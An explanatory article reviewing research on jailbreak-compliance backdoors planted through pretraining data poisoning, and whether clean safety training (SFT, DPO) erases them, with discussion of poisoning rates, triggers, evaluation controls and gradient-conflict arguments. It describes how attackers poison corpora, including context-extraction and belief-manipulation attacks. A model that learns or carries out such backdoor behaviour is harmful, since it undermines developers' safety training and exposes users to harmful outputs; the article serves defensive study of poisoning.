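# Why safety training erases backdoors that make a language model comply with harmful requests

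## What is a jailbreak-compliance backdoor?

A backdoor in a language model is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. On all other inputs, the model behaves like one that nobody has tampered with. In a jailbreak-compliance backdoor, the trigger makes the model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Jailbreaking a chatbot normally means searching for a wording that gets past its refusals. Someone who knows the backdoor's trigger doesn't need to search, because the same string is meant to work for every harmful request.

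Suppose a publisher's chatbot refuses only to give away the endings of detective novels, and an attacker has planted a backdoor in it that is triggered by the made-up word "marblefinch". If a reader asks who the murderer is, the chatbot politely refuses, but if the reader adds "marblefinch" to the question, it names the murderer. Adding the word makes no difference if the reader asks when the novel came out, because the chatbot would answer that question anyway.

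Attackers can plant other behaviours in the same way. A denial-of-service backdoor, for example, makes the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appears, whatever the question. This is much simpler to learn than compliance, because the model only has to recognise the trigger and doesn't have to answer the request coherently. Compliance counts as a backdoor only if the model otherwise refuses harmful requests.

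Triggers also don't have to be odd words. In their survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) list long text templates, topics and cues that cross from one language to another as triggers. They conclude that a trigger is better understood as a conditional pattern than as a single string.

### How a model comes to refuse

A language model learns to refuse requests late in its training. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer trains a network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. This text consists of documents such as web pages, academic papers and computer code, with no labels for good or bad answers. The resulting base model continues text fluently but has not been trained to follow or refuse instructions.

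The Allen Institute for AI published all of the data for its Olmo 3 family of models, so they give a good idea of the scale of pretraining. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the pretraining mix holds 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents, with 76% of the tokens from web pages. Before the base model is finished, it also goes through a shorter stage of training on 100 billion selected tokens, heavy in mathematics, code and question answering.

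Everything after that is post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on prompts paired with responses to imitate, making those responses more likely. Most of the prompts are everyday tasks, but some are harmful requests paired with a refusal or a safe answer. Safety training consists of these harmful-request examples and their counterparts in the next stage.

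The next stage is preference training, where each training example is a prompt with two responses, one of which a human or another model has marked as better. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang et al., 2026) describes the two common ways of using these pairs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a separate reward model to score the preferred response above the rejected one. The chatbot then generates responses, and an algorithm called PPO adjusts it towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot on the pairs without a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, again using the SFT model as the reference. Much of the research on backdoors uses Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a public dataset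 of preference pairs. Part of the dataset covers harmful requests, with the less harmful reply marked as preferred.

Post-training uses little data compared with pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining*, which follows the Olmo 3 recipe, reports 2.1 million SFT examples and 150 thousand preference pairs. One of the safety datasets contributes 10,957 of those examples and 2,203 of those pairs. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts all of Olmo 3's post-training at about 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining total.

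### How researchers measure a backdoor

The poisoning rate is the share of training tokens or examples that the attacker controls. At a rate of 0.1%, an attacker supplies one billion tokens out of every trillion. The rate may not be the best measure of an attacker's effort. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a denial-of-service backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 documents were enough at every size. For the largest model, that was 0.00016% of the training tokens. They measured the backdoor's effect in pretrained models but did not test whether it would last through realistic post-training.

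Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the planted behaviour. For a jailbreak-compliance backdoor, a person or an automated grader must judge whether each reply complies with the harmful request. Sanderson and colleagues read the replies themselves, while Souly and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, classify them. The number of attempts per prompt also varies, and requiring only one success in 32 attempts gives a higher ASR than allowing a single attempt. ASR figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

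A high attack success rate alone does not show that a model has a backdoor, since a model that answers every harmful request would score 100% without any trigger. Researchers also run the prompts without the trigger, and Souly and colleagues added a third test with strings that resemble the trigger. A precise backdoor does not activate in either of these two tests.

Poisoning persists if it still has a measurable effect after post-training, compared with an unpoisoned model. The comparison is necessary because safety training is never perfect. If the poisoned and unpoisoned chatbots both answer 4 in 100 harmful requests with the trigger string attached, the attack success rate (ASR) is 4%, but there is no evidence of persistence.

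### What the attacker can and cannot do

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker is an outsider who can only add documents, with any content, to the text that a developer collects from the web, up to a fixed share of the total. The documents land at random positions in the training data, so the attacker cannot place them at the end, where little clean text would follow. The attacker also does not know the model's architecture or its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

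The attacker also doesn't know the chat template, the markers a developer uses to separate the user's messages from the model's replies. This makes it harder to change how a chatbot behaves in conversation, because the poisoned data has to work in a format the attacker has never seen. The attacker doesn't control post-training either, so every SFT example and preference pair is clean.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, adopt nearly the same assumptions because developers usually curate post-training data privately. They report that a different kind of backdoor, which triggers an action by a software agent, survived clean post-training. Researchers differ on whether post-training data can be trusted. Zhang and colleagues point out that proprietary datasets are often checked manually. Sanderson and colleagues argue that instruction and preference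 data often come from third parties whose integrity nobody can fully verify. Souly and colleagues take a middle position, that an attacker could conceivably infiltrate the outside contractors who supply much fine-tuning data, but that the feasibility of doing so has been studied less.

### Poison before safety training and poison within it

An attacker who can tamper with the post-training data has a much easier task. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on a mixture of ordinary instructions, harmful questions with refusals, and harmful questions that carried the trigger and had harmful answers, with equal numbers of the last two. This mixture trains the model to refuse harmful questions unless the trigger is present, because a model that refused them all would fit the poisoned examples badly. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of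 poisoned examples. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect.

An attacker can also plant the backdoor through preference data. If the attacker labels the harmful reply "preferred" whenever the prompt contains the trigger, the training meant to make the model safer also rewards it for complying with harmful requests when the trigger is present.

When the poison is in the pretraining data, by contrast, the model sees every poisoned document before its first refusal example, and nothing afterwards rewards it for complying with harmful requests when the trigger appears. The backdoor must therefore be strong enough from the start to survive clean safety training. The one that Zhang and colleagues planted had no measurable jailbreak effect after that training.

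Sanderson and colleagues tested a case in between, with poisoned SFT data followed by clean preference training. Their SFT set had 24,500 examples, 4,500 of them refusals. Poisoning 2% of the refusals (90 examples) gave an ASR above 90% after SFT, while the model still refused almost every harmful request without the trigger. Clean RLHF then reduced the ASR to near zero. Clean DPO did the same in a test with a lower poisoning rate of 0.5%. The results held for all four models tested, which had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. This suggests that when the poison enters matters less than whether clean safety training follows.

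However, the near-zero result describes only the model's behaviour. Sanderson and colleagues themselves say that preference training had deactivated the backdoor without eliminating it. That would be suppression, meaning that the behaviour no longer shows but the weights that support it remain.

### Why a developer would want to know

A pretraining corpus is too large for people to read. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents. Automatic filtering and deduplication reduced these to 9.7 billion, from which they drew most of the final mix. Looking at one document of that mix every second, without stopping, would take a person more than 120 years. The filters remove spam, adult sites, non-English text, pages full of symbols or repetition, and near-copies, and a classifier then scores the remaining documents for quality. Filters like these would catch some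 poisoned documents, and Zhang and colleagues grant that a toxicity filter might catch some of their jailbreak documents. But the developer can't search for the trigger without knowing what it is.

Testing the finished model is of limited help in detecting a backdoor. A well-made backdoor doesn't change the model's ordinary behaviour, so the usual evaluations give normal results.

That leaves post-training, where the developer chooses each dataset. If clean safety training reliably erased jailbreak-compliance backdoors, it would protect against undetected poisoned data without any extra work. How far developers can rely on that protection depends on why the erasure happens, and there are two proposed explanations.

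In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) planted backdoors in the weights of BERT, an early language model, and showed that the backdoors could survive later fine-tuning for tasks such as spam detection. They worried that fine-tuning might overwrite the backdoors, and they attributed this to conflicting training updates. Their explanation treats overwriting and conflicting updates as one idea, but it is useful to distinguish them.

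One possible explanation is gradient conflict. Training moves a model's weights in small steps, each in the direction (the gradient) that improves its fit to the current examples. Gradient conflict occurs when a step that improves refusal also worsens the model's fit to the backdoor behaviour. Clean refusal examples don't directly contradict the backdoor, because they never contain the trigger. But a harmful request is mostly the same with or without the trigger, and the model presumably handles both versions with many of the same weights. Learning to refuse the request without the trigger would then also make the model more likely to refuse it with the trigger. If this is right, the refusal examples are what erase the backdoor, and there is no reason to expect the same protection against a backdoor whose behaviour has nothing to do with refusing.

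The rival explanation is general overwriting, in which a model loses a learned behaviour through further training that does not target it. Training on new material keeps changing the model's weights, and a behaviour that the material never exercises may fade. Researchers have long known this effect as catastrophic forgetting. If this explanation is right, the refusals have no special role. Enough further training on recipes or computer code would also erase the backdoor, and should erase other backdoors that started out equally strong.

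## What happened when such a backdoor was planted in pretraining?

The main evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained language models from scratch on poisoned text, gave them ordinary post-training and compared the resulting chatbots with unpoisoned ones. They tested four attacks, each in a separate set of models. Three still had a measurable effect after post-training: a denial-of-service backdoor, a backdoor that makes the model repeat its prompt, and poison that shifts the model's opinions. The fourth, a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not make the chatbots measurably less safe.

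### The models and their training

Zhang and colleagues used the code of OLMo, an earlier generation of the Allen Institute's open models, to train models with 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They trained each on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, the corpus behind the original OLMo. In the poisoned versions, the attacker supplied 0.1% of the tokens, or about 100 million. Zhang and colleagues argue that a real attacker could poison this much, because they estimate that an outsider could alter up to 0.27% of such a corpus through Wikipedia alone.

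The full OLMo training run is about twenty times as long. Cutting it short made it affordable to train so many models but left them rather weak. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard benchmarks, against 63% for the fully trained OLMo of the same size. On ARC-Challenge, a test of hard school science questions, mostly with four options, it scored 25%, about what guessing would give. Zhang and colleagues consider the loss small enough for their models to reasonably approximate fully trained ones. That is easier to accept for a backdoor that produces gibberish than for one that has to produce a coherent answer to a harmful request.

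The five models also differ less in capability than their sizes suggest. Every model was trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the smallest had about 166 tokens per parameter and the largest about 14. The average benchmark score rose only from 47% for the smallest to 51% for the largest. A trend across these models, or the lack of one, is therefore weak evidence about models that are both larger and fully trained.

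For post-training, Zhang and colleagues followed the outline of Meta's published recipe for its Llama 3 models. They began with SFT, using OpenAssistant, a public dataset of conversations with an assistant, for helpfulness, and the preferred replies in HH-RLHF, another public dataset, for safety. Some of those replies are unsafe, so they filtered them with Llama-Guard-2, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. They then applied DPO, using the same two datasets.

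### How Zhang and colleagues scored the four attacks

All the poisoned documents were made-up chats between a user and an assistant. For the three backdoors, the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant's reply showed the planted behaviour.

In the denial-of-service chats, the assistant replied with random characters. To test the finished models, Zhang and colleagues took everyday instructions from a public dataset, added the trigger and measured the perplexity of each reply. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, here Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They counted a reply as gibberish if its perplexity was above 100, which roughly means that the average token had a probability below 1%.

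The second backdoor, context extraction, makes the model repeat its prompt word for word. An attacker could use it to expose private instructions that a company places before the user's message. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of the prompt that reappeared in the reply in the right order, taking the best result from up to ten attempts. As a baseline, they used a handcrafted request to try to get unpoisoned models to reveal their prompts.

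Belief manipulation has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor, and it affects everyone who asks about the topic. The poison covered 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons. In the product chats, the assistant always preferred a randomly chosen side, such as HP printers over Epson. In the factual chats, it always gave the wrong answer, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. Zhang and colleagues wrote 50 questions for each pair and held out ten for testing. Instead of having the model write its own answers, they checked whether it gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the planted side than to one favouring the other side.

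For the jailbreak-compliance backdoor, each poisoned chat paired a harmful request and the trigger with a harmful reply. The requests came from HH-RLHF, the dataset also used for safety training. Zhang and colleagues tested the models on JailbreakBench, a separate public set of harmful requests, adding the trigger to each. They used Llama-Guard-2 to classify replies as safe or unsafe, then compared the share of unsafe replies between the poisoned and unpoisoned models.

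This test is harder to pass than the other three because the model has to write something new that is recognisably harmful. If a reply starts to comply and then collapses into nonsense, the classifier, Llama-Guard-2, will probably mark it as safe. Llama-Guard-2 also chose the safety examples, so any blind spot it has would affect both the examples and the judgements. It would affect poisoned and unpoisoned models alike, so the comparison between them is still fair.

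All of these scores are for models after SFT or after SFT and DPO. Most of the attacks target conversations, which base models can't hold reliably, so Zhang and colleagues printed a few sample replies from the base models without scoring them.

### The results side by side

| Attack | What the score measures | Result after SFT and DPO, at 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Share of triggered replies that are gibberish | Up to 100% |
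| Context extraction | Share of the prompt that the model repeats | Higher than for a handcrafted request to an unpoisoned model, except in the smallest model |
| Belief manipulation | How often the model favours the planted answer | Consistent rise for products and for facts |
| Jailbreak compliance | Share of triggered replies judged unsafe | No consistent rise over unpoisoned models |

In one sample reply from the 7-billion-parameter chatbots, the denial-of-service trigger produced a string of random characters in answer to a question about a person's mood. In another, the context-extraction trigger made the chatbot copy out a long set of instructions and then ramble on. The chatbot with manipulated beliefs falsely claimed, without any trigger, that Texas is slightly smaller than California, and it made up areas for both states to match.

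The denial-of-service backdoor was also precise: without the trigger, the poisoned chatbots produced gibberish no more often than unpoisoned ones.

Zhang and colleagues used the denial-of-service backdoor, the most potent of the four attacks, to find out how little poison is enough. They trained models of all five sizes again with 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001% of the tokens poisoned. The results at 0.01% were similar to those at 0.1%, and the backdoor still clearly persisted at 0.001%, which is about one million tokens. They do not claim that it persisted at 0.0001%, or one token in a million. The jailbreak-compliance backdoor failed at 0.1%, a hundred times the rate that was enough for the denial-of-service backdoor. They didn't vary the rate for the jailbreak-compliance backdoor, so the experiment can't show whether more poison would have helped it persist.

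The success of context extraction depended on model size. In the 604-million-parameter model, the backdoor leaked less of the prompt than the handcrafted request did, but in larger models it leaked more, and its advantage grew with repeated attempts. In the first version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that more capable models are more vulnerable to poisoning in general. In the later version, they suggested only that larger models, which follow instructions better, may be more vulnerable to this attack. They saw no clear pattern with size for the other attacks.

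For the jailbreak-compliance backdoor, Zhang and colleagues show the share of unsafe replies in a bar chart and give no percentages in the text. The chart's scale runs to 60%, so the unpoisoned chatbots may also have given many unsafe replies, which would have made a small effect of the poison harder to see.

The experiment also lacked repeated training runs. Zhang and colleagues planned to release 105 saved models, covering seven poisoning settings, five model sizes and three stages of training. That is one run for each setting and size, so there is no direct measure of how much the results would vary by chance. Still, a strong jailbreak backdoor is unlikely to have gone unnoticed at all five sizes, so the result is good evidence against a large effect on safety and weaker evidence against a small one.

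### The trigger still changed the replies

The poisoning still affected these chatbots. Zhang and colleagues report that adding the trigger to a harmful request made the replies very different from an unpoisoned model's, and that the poisoned model frequently "degenerates", meaning its text breaks down.

Zhang and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter chatbot for a xenophobic speech. It began as if to comply, with "Here is a proposal about that topic", and then repeated a meaningless headline over and over. They also asked how to talk a doctor into prescribing opioids illegally. The unpoisoned model replied that it was no expert and referred the user to a professional, while the poisoned model produced a muddle about fake doctors' orders, which they describe as incoherent "with hints of unsafety". Both models received the same request with the same trigger, so an odd string in the prompt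 can't fully explain the muddle.

Such replies are of little use to an attacker who wants harmful instructions. But they suggest that the poisoned model still reacted to the trigger after safety training, so part of the backdoor may remain in its weights.

Zhang and colleagues say the breakdowns happened "frequently" and give examples, but they don't report a count, so it is unclear how common they were. They could have measured this by scoring the replies for perplexity, as they did for the denial-of-service backdoor. If they had measured coherence as well as safety, the jailbreak poison might have counted as persistent.

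### One result, two explanations

In the first version of the paper, released in October 2024, Zhang and colleagues wrote that "conventional safety fine-tuning overwrites the backdoor". They contrasted this with earlier research on "sleeper agents", in which Evan Hubinger and others fine-tuned backdoors into models and found that safety training mostly failed to remove them. Readers could naturally infer that backdoors from pretraining are more fragile than backdoors from fine-tuning.

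In the version that appeared at ICLR 2025, Zhang and colleagues reject this explanation. They write that the attack's failure was "not due to the success of SFT and DPO" in removing the backdoor. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the model could not reliably produce the jailbreak behaviour even before safety training, because it had not learned to give coherent answers to harmful requests. They suspect that a model needs more examples to learn this behaviour than the others. They conclude that it may be difficult in practice to jailbreak a model by poisoning its pretraining data alone.

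Both versions also mention the short training. The models may not have been capable enough to learn such a complex pattern, and Zhang and colleagues think that a more capable model with enough poisoned data might learn it. If the models were too weak, the same 0.1% might be enough in a fully trained model, but if there were too few examples, the attacker would have to supply more of them however capable the model was.

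Both versions report the same experiment, so the change is not based on a new measurement. The abstract still reports that three out of four attacks "measurably persist through post-training", and the caption of the jailbreak chart still states that jailbreaking does not. The researchers have withdrawn the explanation that safety training erased a working backdoor, but readers can easily take that claim from the remaining wording and cite the paper for it. The new explanation has its own weakness, because it is based on reading samples from the base models rather than on a score.

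### What other researchers have repeated

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the jailbreak test. Other researchers have repeated parts of the experiment, mainly the denial-of-service attack.

The closest replication is in *Train Once, Answer All*, for which Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten unrelated pretraining experiments in a single training run to save computing power. Their main model has 1.5 billion parameters, follows the OLMo 2 design and trained on 210 billion tokens, about twice as many as Zhang and colleagues used. They generated their poison with the original code, using 0.1% of the tokens for context extraction and 0.01% for denial of service. The context extraction trigger made the poisoned model leak far more of its prompts, and the denial-of-service trigger made it produce far more gibberish. An otherwise equivalent unpoisoned model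 did not react to either trigger. Context extraction worked even in a version with only 179 million parameters.

The nine other experiments in the same training data could have affected the result. To check this, Bordt and Pawelczyk continued training a partly trained model with the data of one experiment at a time and measured the effect on the outcomes of the others. They found no significant interactions.

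But they tested their models "without any safety tuning", so their replication confirms only that poisoned pretraining data can create these two backdoors. It doesn't show whether the backdoors would have persisted through safety tuning. They did not repeat the belief manipulation attack or the jailbreak-compliance backdoor.

Souly and colleagues got their 250-document result by repeating the same denial-of-service attack on a larger scale, with 72 models and three training runs for each configuration. The attack failed with only 100 poisoned documents.

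Their threshold for gibberish is fairly close to the one Zhang and colleagues found in different models. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to about 420,000 tokens and 100 to about 168,000. In the earlier experiment, the lowest poisoning rate that clearly worked came to about one million tokens, and the next lower rate came to about 100,000. The comparison is rough because the documents had a different form and the earlier models had also gone through post-training. No comparable figure exists for harmful compliance.

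Souly and colleagues say they chose denial of service because researchers can measure it during pretraining, whereas measuring compliance with harmful instructions often requires fine-tuning the model first. This is probably also why the jailbreak test has had so little follow-up, since a replication would require full pretraining and post-training for every model. Zhang and colleagues' experiments took roughly 175 sextillion arithmetic operations in total.

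The closest later test is a study of software agents by Hu and colleagues, whose team includes three of the original researchers. As in the original study, they trained on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison and used HH-RLHF for clean post-training in both SFT and DPO. They then added a final stage of reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The backdoor survived every stage, though its strength varied widely between configurations. However, it was trained to produce a fixed command, which the model only has to recall. Hu and colleagues leave open whether behaviours that can't be reduced to a memorised string would last as well, and complying with any harmful request is one such behaviour.

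Zhang and colleagues planned to release their models, including the jailbreak-poisoned ones at all five sizes, before post-training, after SFT and after DPO. Other researchers may be able to use these to count the broken replies at each stage without pretraining any models themselves.

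## Was there a working backdoor to erase?

Safety training can only erase a backdoor that worked beforehand. Zhang and colleagues scored their jailbreak-compliance backdoor only after post-training, so they had no earlier score to compare with the result. They waited partly because this kind of backdoor doesn't show in a base model's behaviour.

Souly and colleagues explain in an appendix that a base model has not learned to refuse, so it normally continues a harmful request with harmful text. A trigger for compliance therefore doesn't change the model's behavior. Researchers can test whether the backdoor works only after safety training, when success means harmful answers with the trigger and refusals without it.

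Before the publisher trains its chatbot to keep endings secret, the chatbot names the murderer with or without the trigger "marblefinch". If it refuses in both cases after the training, the test results don't show whether the training erased the link between the trigger and the answer or the chatbot never learned that link.

For some experiments, Souly and colleagues avoided the problem by planting a backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German. A base model hardly ever does this on its own, so they could measure the attack success rate (ASR) during pretraining. This rate also depends little on how capable the model is, whereas harmfulness scores may depend on it a good deal, because a weak model can fail to write a harmful answer even if the trigger works.

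Souly and colleagues showed that training erased their German backdoor. They planted it in Pythia-6.9B, an open base model, where it reached a high attack success rate (ASR). They then imitated safety training by teaching the model to answer German questions in English, and the ASR fell almost to zero. They say this agrees with the earlier finding that jailbreak backdoors mostly don't persist. But they had scores for the German backdoor from before and after the training, and only the later score exists for the jailbreak backdoor.

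### The evidence from before post-training

For a jailbreak-compliance backdoor to work, the model must be able to answer harmful requests coherently and must connect doing so with the trigger. A base model's replies can show whether it has the ability, but not whether it has learned the connection. Zhang and colleagues' explanation, that the model had not learned to answer coherently, concerns the ability. They could have scored the base models' replies for coherence, but they printed only one reply.

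They had used the trigger when asking the 7-billion-parameter base model for a plan to smuggle drugs through airport security. The reply opens with a disclaimer, offers some help and then drifts into a garbled remark about a home test. It is useless, but it isn't a refusal. The harmful reply that Zhang and colleagues print as an example of their poisoned data also opens with a disclaimer, followed by suggestions. The model may have learned the style of the poisoned replies without their substance, though one reply can't show how often this happened.

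The jailbreak reply appears beside replies from the base models poisoned for context extraction and belief manipulation. The researchers call those two replies almost perfect, but don't say the same of the jailbreak reply. The first version of the paper already had all three replies and the same comments, and there Zhang and colleagues attributed the failure to safety training. Hand-picked samples are also generally weak evidence. For example, the researchers describe the copied prompt as exact, but the printed copy skips part of it.

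The models' general weakness could explain why the jailbreak reply became incoherent. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on the benchmarks, below the 56% of the fully trained OLMo with only 1 billion parameters. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, it scored 53%, while the smallest model in the experiment scored 61%.

Yet weak models can write connected text. The base model poisoned for belief manipulation, which had the same size and share of poison, wrote a fluent paragraph recommending HP printers. Its task was narrower, because the poison covered only 100 comparisons and the question was about one of them. An unpoisoned chatbot also gave a readable but confused reply to a harmful request after post-training. Ordinary chat examples had evidently taught it to hold a conversation.

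This points to a gap in the published explanation, because later training can supply an ability that the base model lacks. When Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor for software agents, the ASR was low in the base models, which had not yet learned the chat template, and the backdoor appeared only after clean SFT. In the strongest configuration, the agent then produced the planted command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of triggered prompts. A base model with a low ASR may therefore have already learned to link the trigger to the command, but be unable to act on that link yet.

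The same could be true of the jailbreak backdoor. SFT might have taught the poisoned model to answer coherently while its refusal examples broke the link between the trigger and compliance. In that case, safety training would have erased a link the model had learned, even though the backdoor had never worked by itself.

### What the final test could miss

In the test after post-training, Llama-Guard-2 probably labeled the broken replies as safe, which would lower the share of replies counted as unsafe and make the backdoor look weaker than it is.

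Hu and colleagues used another model to check whether the commands they had counted as successes would run, and 98.5% passed with one trigger and 93.7% with another. For the jailbreak backdoor, it would be more useful to check the replies counted as safe, to find out how many were refusals and how many were nonsense.

The researchers may also have tested for the backdoor in the wrong chat format. The poisoned chats imitated the templates of five other chat models in plain text, while the finished chatbots used OLMo's own template, which marks the speakers with special tokens. A model could have learned to comply with harmful requests in the poisoned chats' formats but not in OLMo's. The backdoor would then still exist, but the tests would have missed it.

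The other three attacks had the same mismatch and survived, so the mismatch alone can't explain the failure. But producing gibberish or copying a prompt may carry over to a new format more easily than answering a harmful request does. Hu and colleagues also tested poison written as chats in unfamiliar templates. With a rare string as the trigger, the agent produced the planted command on at most 1% of prompts. They didn't test poison in matching templates, so the cause is unclear. A direct check would be to give the jailbreak-poisoned chatbots triggered requests in the poison's own templates.

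On present evidence, the backdoor was probably half-formed at best when safety training began. The base model's garbled reply, the chatbots' broken replies and the models' general weakness all fit this account. However, none of this evidence rules out the possibility that the trigger was linked to compliance and that safety training removed the link.

### How much of the effect belongs to the backdoor?

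Even with a perfect classifier, researchers have to choose the right comparison. An odd string can upset the refusals of a model that nobody has poisoned. Poison full of harmful chats can also make a model less safe when the trigger is absent. A calculation called a difference in differences removes both effects. The percentages in this example are invented:

| Share of unsafe replies (invented) | With the trigger | Without the trigger | Difference |
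|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 34% | 10% | 24 points |
| Clean model | 30% | 9% | 21 points |

Adding the trigger raises the unsafe share by 24 points in the poisoned model and by 21 points in the clean model, which has no backdoor, so the backdoor adds 3 points. Testing only the poisoned model would put the effect at 24 points. Comparing the two models only on triggered prompts would give 4 points, but the poisoned model is already 1 point higher without the trigger. Zhang and colleagues report only the comparison on triggered prompts for the jailbreak backdoor.

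An effect of 3 points is also hard to tell from chance. Suppose each of the four percentages comes from 100 separate prompts. The standard error of the result, in percentage points, is then

100 × √[(0.34 × 0.66 + 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.09 × 0.91) / 100] ≈ 7.8,

which gives a 95% margin of about 15 points either way. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 2,600 prompts for each percentage. Using the same prompts in all four tests would probably reduce that number.

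Incoherent replies could hide a much larger effect. If a third of the poisoned model's triggered replies were nonsense that the classifier marked as safe, the 34 unsafe replies in every 100 would come from about 67 coherent ones, so about half of the coherent replies would be unsafe. That rate may not apply to all requests, because the ones that led to nonsense may differ from the rest.

The calculation also covers only one moment in training, so a three-point difference after safety training could be what remains of a strong backdoor or all that the model ever learned.

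### Controls that would settle the matter

Researchers would need to measure response probabilities at each stage to tell these cases apart. For each harmful request, they would prepare a harmful answer and a refusal, then calculate the probability the model gives each one, with and without the trigger. If the trigger raises the probability of the harmful answer relative to the refusal more in the poisoned model than in a clean one, the poisoned model has learned the link.

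Comparing response probabilities works even in a base model, because the model doesn't have to write anything and a harmful answer that is already likely can still become more likely. Zhang and colleagues did this for belief manipulation but not for the jailbreak backdoor. A large shift in probability after pretraining that disappears after SFT or DPO would be evidence of erasure. If the base model shows no shift, even in the poison's own templates, it probably never learned the link.

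The replies also need a separate score for coherence, before and after post-training. Perplexity would detect random characters, but it could miss a reply that just repeats one headline, because repetition is easy to predict. So a person or another model would have to judge whether each reply makes sense as an answer.

Another control would be to post-train the same poisoned and clean base models only for helpfulness, replacing the harmful-request examples with an equal amount of ordinary conversation. If the trigger produced coherent harmful answers after this training but not after full post-training, the harmful-request examples would be responsible for the loss. If the triggered replies were just as muddled as after full post-training, the backdoor was probably weak from the start. Chatbots with no safety training may answer harmful requests even without the trigger, so this test would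 also need the response probabilities.

Souly and colleagues came closest to this with the German backdoor. They gave some of their Pythia models ordinary instruction tuning on 52,000 examples before the simulated safety training, and skipped this step for others. The simulated safety training brought the attack success rate almost to zero in both groups. But every model went through that training, and switching languages is a much simpler behaviour than complying with harmful requests.

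The control that takes the most compute is repeating the whole experiment with several random seeds, the numbers that set the random parts of a training run, because each seed requires new pretraining. Hu and colleagues trained their main poisoned models with three seeds. In one configuration they report an average ASR of 10.5%, but one seed gave 20.0%, so the other two averaged about 6%. With a single run, as in the jailbreak test, they could have reported about twice the average or little more than half of it.

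## Does refusal training push directly against the backdoor?

According to the gradient-conflict explanation, each training step towards refusing harmful requests also moves the model away from the backdoor. If so, safety training should remove a jailbreak-compliance backdoor faster than the same amount of unrelated training would. Whether the explanation is plausible depends on what SFT and DPO change, and on how far that change carries over to requests with the trigger.

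### What SFT and DPO change

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits an example. In SFT, each example is a prompt x with a response y, and the loss is

L_SFT = −log p(y | x).

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives the whole response, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The loss is about 3.0 if a refusal has a probability of 5%, and about 0.02 if it has a probability of 98%.

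An SFT refusal example contains no harmful reply. Training on it makes harmful replies less likely only because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so raising the probability of the refusal lowers the total probability of all other responses. The responses that become less likely could be harmful replies, but they could also be other refusals.

DPO uses a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ to the same prompt. Its loss is

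L_DPO = −log σ( β × [ log( p(y⁺ | x) / p_SFT(y⁺ | x) ) − log( p(y⁻ | x) / p_SFT(y⁻ | x) ) ] ).

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The probabilities marked p_SFT come from a frozen copy of the model saved after SFT, and β is a positive constant that the developer chooses. The first logarithm measures how much the probability of the preferred response has changed since SFT, and the second measures the same for the rejected response. The loss falls as the first logarithm increases relative to the second.

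When the prompt is a harmful request and the rejected response is a harmful reply, DPO lowers the probability of that reply relative to the safe one. The safe reply doesn't necessarily become more likely, because both probabilities can fall as long as the harmful reply's falls by a larger factor.

DPO also keeps changing a model that already refuses. SFT barely changes the model once a refusal is likely, but DPO measures progress from the SFT model, so every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69, at the first step. Even a request that the model already refuses therefore produces a sizeable update.

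### The effect of one refusal step

Let θ stand for all the model's weights and g_refusal for the gradient of the refusal loss, which points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest. A training step goes the opposite way:

θ_new = θ − η g_refusal,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The backdoor has a loss too, though the developer never computes it. It is the SFT loss for a harmful request with the trigger, paired with a harmful answer. If the step is small, the backdoor loss changes by roughly its own gradient times the movement of the weights:

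L_backdoor(θ_new) − L_backdoor(θ) ≈ g_backdoor · (θ_new − θ) = −η (g_backdoor · g_refusal).

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the sum is negative, which is called gradient conflict, the refusal step increases the backdoor loss, so the model fits the backdoor worse. If it is positive, refusal training strengthens the backdoor. If it is zero, a small step leaves the backdoor loss about where it was. For example, suppose a model has only two weights, g_refusal is (2, −1) and g_backdoor is (−1, 1). The dot product is −2 − 1 = −3, so with a learning rate of 0.01 the backdoor loss rises by about 0.03.

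Researchers usually divide the dot product by the lengths of both gradients to get the cosine similarity, which is −1 for opposite directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and 1 for identical ones.

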